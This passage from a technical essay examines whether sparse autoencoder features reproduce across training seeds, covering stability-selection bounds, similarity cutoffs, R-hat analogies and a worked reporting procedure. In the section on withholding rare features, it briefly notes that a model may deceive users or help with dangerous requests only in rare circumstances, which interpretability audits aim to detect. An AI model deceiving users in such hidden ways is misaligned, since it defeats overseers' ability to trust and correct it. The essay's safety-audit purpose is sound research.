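With 1,000 genes, 50 selected per run and π = 0.9, the limit is 2,500/(0.8 × 1,000), or about three.

The argument is short if the runs come in pairs that use opposite halves of the data:

1. If the method does no worse than guessing and treats all irrelevant variables alike, it selects each of them from a given half with a probability of at most q/p.
2. The two halves share no data, so it selects an irrelevant variable from both with a probability of at most (q/p)².
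3. A variable selected in a share π of all runs must appear in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs.
4. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Adding up at most p irrelevant variables gives the limit.

Restarts fail at step 2. Suppose each irrelevant gene has a 5% chance of looking relevant in a particular sample, and the method then selects it from any starting values. Every restart on that sample selects the same 50 or so irrelevant genes, and all of them pass the threshold, although the formula gives about three. These genes would usually not look relevant in a different half of the data. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) defines the selection probability over both the data and the procedure's own randomness, but restarts vary only the procedure's randomness.

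A recent version of the theorem, in *2D Stability Selection* (2026), requires each run to use only its own half of the data, with settings fixed in advance or calculated from that half alone. An SAE researcher who wanted a similar guarantee would therefore have to train each run on separate texts and could not tune k on all the texts together.

Statisticians also disagree about how realistic step 1 is. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) calls the original assumptions unachievable in practice, and notes that a method which selects variables in groups no longer treats them alike. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) is less concerned, arguing that an irrelevant variable is hard to regard as noise if it is so closely correlated with a relevant one that the method selects it unusually often. Shah and Samworth's version, in *Variable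 selection with error control* (2011), avoids the question because it needs no assumption about irrelevant variables. It uses pairs of complementary halves of the data, and limits the number of variables that pass even though the underlying method rarely selects them. This is closer to what SAE researchers want, because they have no independent definition of an irrelevant feature.

Even with resampling, the original formula would not be useful for SAEs. Variable selection starts with a list of candidates, whereas an SAE creates its own. The anchor's features could serve as the list, with a feature counted as selected when it reappears, but the formula is informative only if each run selects a small part of the list. In GPT-2, about 75% of features reappear in an average run. With 16,384 features and π = 0.95, the upper limit on false selections would be about 10,200, which is more than the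 roughly 8,500 features that pass.

The theorem suits pipelines that choose a few items from many. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches DNA and RNA sequences for properties that predict a biological outcome. The pipeline reduces each model to its ten most important properties, and its first reliability test checks whether the same properties would appear on random subsamples of the data.

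### What share of the features must pass

No formula gives the third cutoff, because the acceptable number of failures depends on what a mistake costs. Simulated data can at least show what a given pass share means:

1. Simulate activations from known features, with the same width, dictionary size and k as the real SAE, and with similar feature frequencies and correlations.
2. Train several SAEs from different seeds. For every learned feature, record its agreement with the other runs and its similarity to the nearest true feature.
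3. For each possible cutoff, calculate how many of the passing features match no true feature, and how many of the failing ones do.
4. Repeat the procedure on data of the same shape without sparse structure, to see what share passes when it shouldn't.

The simulation has to be realistic. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) criticizes existing toy experiments for using too few features, typically fewer than ten, with unrealistic properties. Recovery can differ greatly between simulations. In the small simulation by Song and colleagues, TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary with a similarity of 0.97. In the synthetic test of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. A pass share calibrated on the first simulation could be far too optimistic for the second.

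The same study shows that the usual quality scores can't replace known features in this calibration. On real activations, baselines whose feature directions or activation patterns were partly random did almost as well as trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

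### Features that change status at the cutoff

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, show how much results can depend on the exact similarity cutoff. They generated data from 384 known features in 100 dimensions, drawing three features for each data point, and trained SAEs with 1,024 entries from three seeds. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned vector was above the cutoff. This tests recovery of the true features rather than matching between runs, but both use cutoffs in the same way.

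| Seed | Recovered at 0.8 | Recovered at 0.9 | Recovered at 0.927 | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 97.7% | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.902 |
| **1** | 98.2% | 68.8% | 33.1% | 0.907 |
| **2** | 97.4% | 64.3% | 21.9% | 0.901 |

The cutoff of 0.927 comes from a formula based on how close the true features lie to one another. At that cutoff, 55% of the features counted as recovered with only one or two of the three seeds. The average best cosine, which needs no cutoff, differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds.

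The 55% is close to the 59% that would have changed status if each SAE had recovered its 22% to 33% of the features at random. At this cutoff, knowing that one run recovered a feature therefore barely helps predict whether the next run will. Between any two seeds, 134 to 151 features changed status, but the total number recovered changed by only 12 to 43 because gains and losses largely cancelled out.

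Lowering the cutoff to 0.8 would solve the problem in one sense, because each run misses so few features there that at most 7% could change status. But at 0.8 one learned vector can match two of these true features at once, so it could count as recovering both. Tajfar and Tajfar prove that this can't happen if the cutoff is above 0.839.

They also tried to certify single features. A feature is certified if its cosine exceeds the cutoff by more than its learned vector could have moved, because it must then still count as recovered in the other dictionary. The certificates were never wrong, and they worked for small artificial changes to a dictionary, but no recovered feature qualified for one across seeds. They failed even between two checkpoints of the same run, where the vectors near a true feature typically moved by about 21 degrees and the typical margin was only about 3 or 4 degrees.

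### Reporting curves instead of one number

The average cosine is stable, but it can't show which features to trust. A curve of the share of features that pass at each cutoff shows more. The area under it is the average cosine, and its slope shows where small changes would alter which features pass. In the experiment by Tajfar and Tajfar, recovery drops from roughly 65% to 27% as the cutoff rises from 0.9 to 0.927, which means that many features are close to the cutoff and small changes can move them across it. A cutoff on a flat part of the curve separates features more reliably.

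Gerasimov and colleagues publish such curves, so readers can see that their ranking of SAE types doesn't depend on the cutoff of 0.7.

The cutoff on the reappearance rate should be treated the same way. Among GPT-2 features with good explanations, 6,547 had a rate of 0.95 or more and another 1,053 were between 0.90 and 0.95, so lowering the cutoff for stable features to 0.90 would add 16%. At the other end, 1,020 features had a rate below 0.05 and only 220 were between 0.05 and 0.10. These 220 look different from the features below 0.05, since 20.5% of their explanations contain the word "phrase", compared with 4.1%. Features just above the lower cutoff are a mixture, and reporting the whole distribution avoids forcing them into either group.

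A study without room for curves can report several criteria together. Jedryszek and Crook, for example, report the average best cosine, the share of features with a decoder match, and the share that passes the strict test on encoder and decoder. A study should also state which features it counts. Jedryszek and Crook leave out features whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.1 or less. This cutoff is arbitrary too, but almost all the features in their SAEs have cosines far from it, so moving it would change little.

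### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a single run which features would reappear in other runs. They calculated six statistics for every feature of a Pythia-70M SAE, including how often and how strongly it fires and how much worse the reconstruction gets without it. They then trained a simple classifier to separate features that matched in both other runs from features that matched in neither.

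The classifier ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time (AUROC 0.869), compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The strongest single predictor, with an AUROC of 0.816, is neighbour crowding, a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to return. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions.

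Crowding may predict matches because it marks parts of activation space important enough that every run represents them with many features. It could also predict them simply because a feature in a dense region has more candidates nearby, but two controls count against this. In the first, Lim and colleagues rotated the partner dictionary and labelled the features with the highest remaining similarity as stable. Crowding predicted these labels no better than guessing (0.501). In the second, matched features fired on the same text, most of all in the most crowded regions.

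An AUROC of 0.869 is good for ranking features but weak for accepting them one by one. If the scores of both groups are roughly bell-shaped with the same spread, a cutoff that keeps 90% of the stable features also keeps 38% of the unstable ones. In this SAE, 76% of the labelled features were stable, so about 88% of the features kept would be stable. The labels are also limited because they come from only two comparisons, but the result held up in a separate check with four comparisons per feature.

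The classifier also has to be trained on repeated runs before it can be used on a single run. Lim and colleagues found that it transfers well within a model family. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.848 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for one trained on Pythia-160M's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the statistics varies 142 times as much in that model and dominated the result. Rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own range, which requires no labels, raised the score to 0.772. A classifier trained on SAEs after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same SAEs after 1 billion, and rescaling lowered that score. At k = 256, where few features are stable, even a classifier trained on that setting's own labels scored only 0.708.

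Given these limits, the method is most useful for deciding which features to examine first. It is a poor substitute for restarts when testing whether an SAE suits the activations at all, because the classifier ranks features within a dictionary and will put some at the top even if none would reappear after a restart. Nobody has tested it on activations without learned structure.

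## Should an interpretability pipeline withhold features when runs disagree?

Once every feature has a reappearance rate, someone has to decide what happens to the features with low ones. A pipeline has four options.

| Option | What the reader gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole decomposition | Nothing, if average agreement is below a cutoff | One number settles the fate of thousands of features |
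| Withhold single features | Only the features that returned often enough | Real but rare features disappear |
| Report subspaces | The region of activation space that recurs | A large region says little about concepts |
| Report everything with reappearance rates | Every feature, and how often it returned | The reader has to take the rates seriously |

Rejecting the whole decomposition makes sense when agreement is close to its null baseline, because there is little to save. When agreement is higher, a tiny difference in it can decide whether the whole decomposition is rejected. With a cutoff of 0.80 on average cosine, the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues would pass on Pythia-160M, where they scored 0.82, and fail on Gemma-2 2B, where they scored 0.79.

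Withholding individual features is less wasteful, but the number withheld depends heavily on the threshold. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, keeping only features with a reappearance rate of at least 95% would withhold about 7,900 of the 16,384. Withholding only features with a rate of at most 5% would remove about 1,600.

The fourth option is the best default. It keeps the information that the others discard, and a reader who wants a strict cutoff can still apply one. A pipeline should withhold the stronger claims about features, such as the claim that a dictionary lists what a model represents.

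### What statistical software does when runs disagree

Bayesian statisticians have faced a similar decision for decades. They often fit models by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates a long random sequence of parameter values called a chain, and they run several chains from different starting points. The usual check on the chains is R-hat. For each parameter,

R-hat = √(V/W),

where W is the average variance within the chains and V estimates the total variance, including the differences between the chains' averages. If all the chains cover the same range, R-hat is close to 1.

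Gelman and Rubin recommended an R-hat cutoff of 1.1 in 1992. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) lowered it to 1.01 in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, because R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains have converged. Suppose half the chains settle around one value and half around another. By the formula, R-hat exceeds 1.1 only once the two values are about 0.9 standard deviations apart, but it exceeds 1.01 when they are about 0.3 apart.

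A stricter cutoff alone would not have been enough. Vehtari and colleagues simulated sets of four chains in which one chain had only a third of the variance of the others, so it missed the extremes. The old R-hat stayed well below 1.1 every time. They therefore changed the formula too, and recommend running at least four chains and using the results only if R-hat is below 1.01.

Stan, a popular Bayesian program, leaves users to decide whether to use results when runs disagree. Its troubleshooting guide, *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems*, describes warnings but no cases where the program withholds estimates. The guide advises users not to trust their estimates until they understand the warning, but says an R-hat below 1.1 is often good enough early in an analysis. The blog post *maybe its time to let the old ways die* (2019) compares R-hat to a car's fuel light. The driver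 needs petrol if the light is on, but should still check the gauge if it is off. The post also calls the new cutoff of 1.01 fairly arbitrary.

Mplus, a program that can sort people into hidden classes, compares restarts by how well they fit, not by their components. In *Random Starts*, a thread on the program's discussion board, Lee (2007) asked about a warning that no second start of a four-class model had reached the best likelihood, so the solution might be only a local optimum. Bengt Muthén, one of the program's developers, recommended more starts and said that if many starts still fail to find the best likelihood again, the data may not support that many classes. He left it to the user to infer from such disagreement that the model was poorly suited to the data.

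Later posts in the thread describe two problems that a rule blocking output whenever Mplus gave this warning would have missed. One user's best log-likelihood was −8082.75, the next was −8083.56, and the other seven were all about −8083.64. Mplus gave no warning, yet the second-best run had found different kinds of classes. Another user found one solution many times among 5,000 starts, then a different one many times among 10,000. Muthén concluded that the first must have been a local optimum.

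The software for mutational signatures is an exception, because it does block unstable solutions.

R-hat also has a firmer basis than any check on SAEs. In theory, chains that ran forever would usually all converge to the same distribution, so disagreement means that the chains are unfinished or stuck. SAEs trained on language models have no such guarantee, and two SAEs may disagree because they found different but equally good solutions. Stan has a stronger case for blocking output, yet it only warns, so it is hard to justify an SAE pipeline that hides features automatically.

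### What interpretability researchers do and recommend

Some published SAE studies routinely measure agreement between runs. *PhysSAE* reports the mean and median similarity of matched features and the shares with similarity above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and it interprets its networks despite low agreement. Jedryszek and Crook report agreement between seeds as one of their standard measures. Neither study removes features because they fail to reappear in another run.

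The DNA and RNA pipeline of Saveliev and colleagues is closer to an automatic check. It tests whether the same sequence properties reappear in random subsamples, then whether each one is associated with the outcome on its own, and then whether the model loses accuracy without it. The software writes its report only after these tests.

In SAE research, the closest example of withholding is a dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues built from the most reproducible features of many runs, but they trained it further instead of publishing a shortened list. Users of Gemma Scope can't measure dependence on the seed because all its SAEs use the same one.

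Three recent proposals favour reporting over withholding. Song and colleagues want anyone who designs, benchmarks or releases SAEs to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. In their experience, two or three runs give a stable average. They accept that a one-off study with a fixed design may do better to use its compute for longer training, but they say it should then state the missing comparison as a limitation.

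*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state how uncertain a finding is, what null they compared it with, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

Barez, Wu and colleagues make similar recommendations in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large review from November 2026. They advise researchers to report stability across seeds together with the shares of dead and duplicate features, and to report both robust and fragile findings, separating the two. They also recommend describing an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

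### The case for withholding

A finding that depends on one seed is hard to build on. Song and colleagues argue that if features change between runs, any circuit described in terms of those features is suspect and hard to validate. Barez and colleagues raise a related problem for comparing SAE designs. If the difference between two designs is smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same design, it may be due to chance, and few published comparisons have checked for this.

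If researchers all used the same released SAE, they could accumulate findings about its features, even those that don't reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different seed. But any claims about the language model based on those features would still depend on an arbitrary choice of seed.

Another argument for withholding is that plausible explanations are easy to produce. In a small demonstration, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT language model with random weights. A simple classifier could read the sentiment from the model's activations with non-trivial accuracy, although the model had learned nothing. Checking whether runs agree catches some errors that a reader of explanations would miss, as the comparison with a random GPT-2 showed.

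But printing a feature's reappearance rate next to its explanation gives readers the same protection as withholding unstable features. Withholding also makes readers more likely to assume that the remaining features are real. Song and colleagues warn that people may mistake consistency for truth, which would give flawed explanations unwarranted authority.

Readers may ignore the rates, and I find this argument for withholding features the hardest to answer on purely technical grounds. A label such as "returned in 1 of 4 restarts" is easily lost when someone quotes the explanation elsewhere. A sensible compromise is to hide low-rate features from the default view of a feature browser but keep them, with their rates, in the released data.

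### The case against withholding

Paulo and Belrose take a pragmatic view of SAEs, in which a feature can be worth having even if it doesn't reappear in another run. Song and colleagues reply that a pragmatic decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable. They agree that exploring the features of a single run has value, but want claims about causes, safety verification or a canonical set of features to be backed by measured stability. The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses. An analyst looking for ideas in a dictionary loses a lot if the pipeline has already removed half of its features.

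Rare features are a more serious problem for withholding, especially in safety work. A model may deceive its users or help with a dangerous request only in unusual circumstances, so the relevant feature may rarely fire. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the number of dictionary entries for a group of features grew with roughly the 1.34th power of the group's frequency, so a group ten times as common got about 22 times as many entries. In a larger simulation with 400,000 true features and 1,000 entries, similarity between runs rose with feature frequency, and SAEs learned the rarest features inconsistently or not at all.

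Song and colleagues warn that, under their own proposal, consistency scores may lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups, less-resourced languages or infrequent behaviours.

When a feature might reveal a dangerous behaviour, a low reappearance rate is a reason to check it sooner and more carefully rather than withhold it. A false lead wastes some of an investigator's time, but hiding the only feature that reveals the behaviour could defeat the purpose of the audit. One argument for withholding is that most unstable features in GPT-2 respond to fragments of spelling, so a typical low-rate feature is unlikely to reveal a hidden danger, but auditors are looking for the exceptions.

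Another objection is that five restarts take five times the compute of one. Barez and colleagues concede that evaluating a method on every dimension they propose may be prohibitively expensive for large studies. Showing that a single feature returns in at least 95% of runs requires training about 60 SAEs, and few people have the compute to do that for a large model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that its recommended checks often take little compute, since many nulls need at most one pass through the network. That holds for a simple classifier, but a random-weights control for an SAE requires training new SAEs. The single-run classifier of Lim and colleagues takes less compute, but it can only rank features, not certify them. When restarts would take too much compute, a report should say that nobody has measured the features' stability and make only claims that don't depend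 on it.

A causal test can support a feature that only one run has found. If removing the feature reliably changes what the model does, it would be odd to withhold that result because another SAE divided the activations differently. Interventions can also mislead, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which causal methods produced explanations even for random networks. This is a reason to run interventions with controls, but it doesn't justify rejecting their results just because seeds disagree.

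Analysts sometimes need a shortlist because they can't read 16,384 explanations. Li's experiments on vision models suggest choosing features by effect rather than by cosine. On most SAEs, the features whose removal had nearly the same effect in all other seeds reconstructed more variance than an equal number of features with the highest cosines. On new images, this advantage remained positive on average in all three settings, although it reversed for some SAEs.

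### What each type of claim needs

A claim that removing a direction changes the model's behaviour can be supported without agreement between SAEs, because the evidence comes from the experiment. The SAE was only used to choose which direction to test.

However, the experiment has to cover enough inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact causal effects of connections inside a small GPT-2 on a task where the model has to identify which person in a story receives something. The effect of the same connection varied greatly between inputs of the same kind. An effect seen on five prompts may therefore disappear on the next five, so the analyst should report an average with an interval. The analyst should also compare the result with the effects of random directions, since a large enough push in almost any direction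 will change a model's output.

"This feature is how the model represents legal language" is a stronger claim. Barez and colleagues propose three tests for whether a feature is a meaningful unit:

- Necessity: the behaviour weakens when the analyst removes the feature.
- Sufficiency: the feature alone can produce the behaviour.
- Specificity: removing the feature has little effect on other behaviours.

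A feature could pass all three and still not be the only candidate. If another run finds a different feature that also passes, the analyst has no basis for calling either one "the model's legal feature". The analyst then needs either to show that runs agree or to make a more modest claim about a group of features.

Interventions can't establish the claim that "these are the model's features," because testing features one at a time doesn't show that the list as a whole is the right one. The claim requires high agreement, well above a null baseline, between runs with similarly low losses. Even that isn't sufficient, since all the runs may share a mistake. The claim fails for the Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, which shared less than half of their features. A researcher could still publish the features that recur across runs and describe them as the reproducible part of what this training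 recipe finds.

The claim that the model lacks a particular feature is the weakest of these. It matters for safety because, as Paulo and Belrose explain, some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and then verify that the model will never lie. But many features in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had no match in any other run, so a single run misses many features that other runs find.

Adding runs helps less than one might expect. If a feature appears in a share p of runs, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

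| Share of runs that find the feature | Chance that one run misses it | Chance that nine runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% | 5 |
| 25% | 75% | 8% | 11 |
| 5% | 95% | 63% | 59 |

The last row describes the rare, unstable features that an auditor may care about most. The calculation also leaves out anything the SAE can't represent, which every run would miss.

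A missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because several other features may represent it together. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods, such as a classifier trained on labelled examples, may be more reliable when researchers know which concept they are looking for. If the classifier can't find the concept in the activations, that is better evidence of absence than a missing SAE feature, though the model may still represent the concept in a form the classifier can't read.

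### A procedure for one SAE

Suppose an analyst has trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a language model and wants to report a feature that fires on legal disclaimers. The analyst first trains four more SAEs with the same data and settings but new seeds. The numbers in the later steps are invented for illustration.

1. Compare the losses of the five runs. If one run is clearly worse, its search probably failed, so the analyst replaces it and says so. If the losses are nearly equal, Muthén's advice for nearly equal likelihoods applies: look at the solutions themselves.

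2. Check convergence by measuring agreement at several checkpoints. Lim and colleagues found that stability followed an S-shaped curve during training when 64 or 128 features were active, so a flat stretch early on doesn't mean that training has finished. At 256, where stability had collapsed, longer training barely helped, so reducing the number of active features is a better first remedy there.

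3. Compare the average agreement with a null. The analyst can rotate one dictionary at random 20 times and recompute the score each time, which requires no training. If the real score beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This is an easy test to pass, so if the budget allows it, the analyst also trains two SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights. If agreement is no higher than in the controls, the analyst should stop treating the dictionary as a description of the model and use it only as a source of directions to test.

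4. Rate each feature by counting how many of the other four runs contain a match. "1 of 4" is better than "25%", because four comparisons can't pin down a rate. Suppose that the disclaimer feature returns in one of the four.

5. Look for the same structure in the other three runs. On texts with disclaimers, the analyst checks whether a small group of features in each of those SAEs can reproduce what the original feature contributes, and compares the result with random groups of the same size. If it can, the finding belongs to the group. Stitching the feature into the other SAEs then shows whether they missed any information.

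6. Intervene. Suppose the model normally adds a disclaimer to 80% of its answers to legal questions, and to 60% after the analyst removes the feature. The necessity score of Barez and colleagues is then 1 − 60/80 = 0.25, so the feature contributes to the behaviour but most of it survives without the feature. If the same removal shifts three unrelated behaviours by 2, 1 and 2 percentage points, the specificity score is 20/(20 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. The analyst repeats the test with random features that fire equally often, and resamples the questions to get an interval.

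7. Report the result at the strength that the evidence supports. Here the analyst can write that removing this direction made disclaimers 20 points less common, with the interval and the effect of the random features beside it. The feature returned in one of four restarts, so the report shouldn't call it the model's disclaimer feature. The analyst releases the full dictionary with a count for every feature, and states the matching rule and the similarity cutoff. If no feature in the dictionary fires on medical disclaimers, the report can say that this SAE didn't find one, but not that the model has none.
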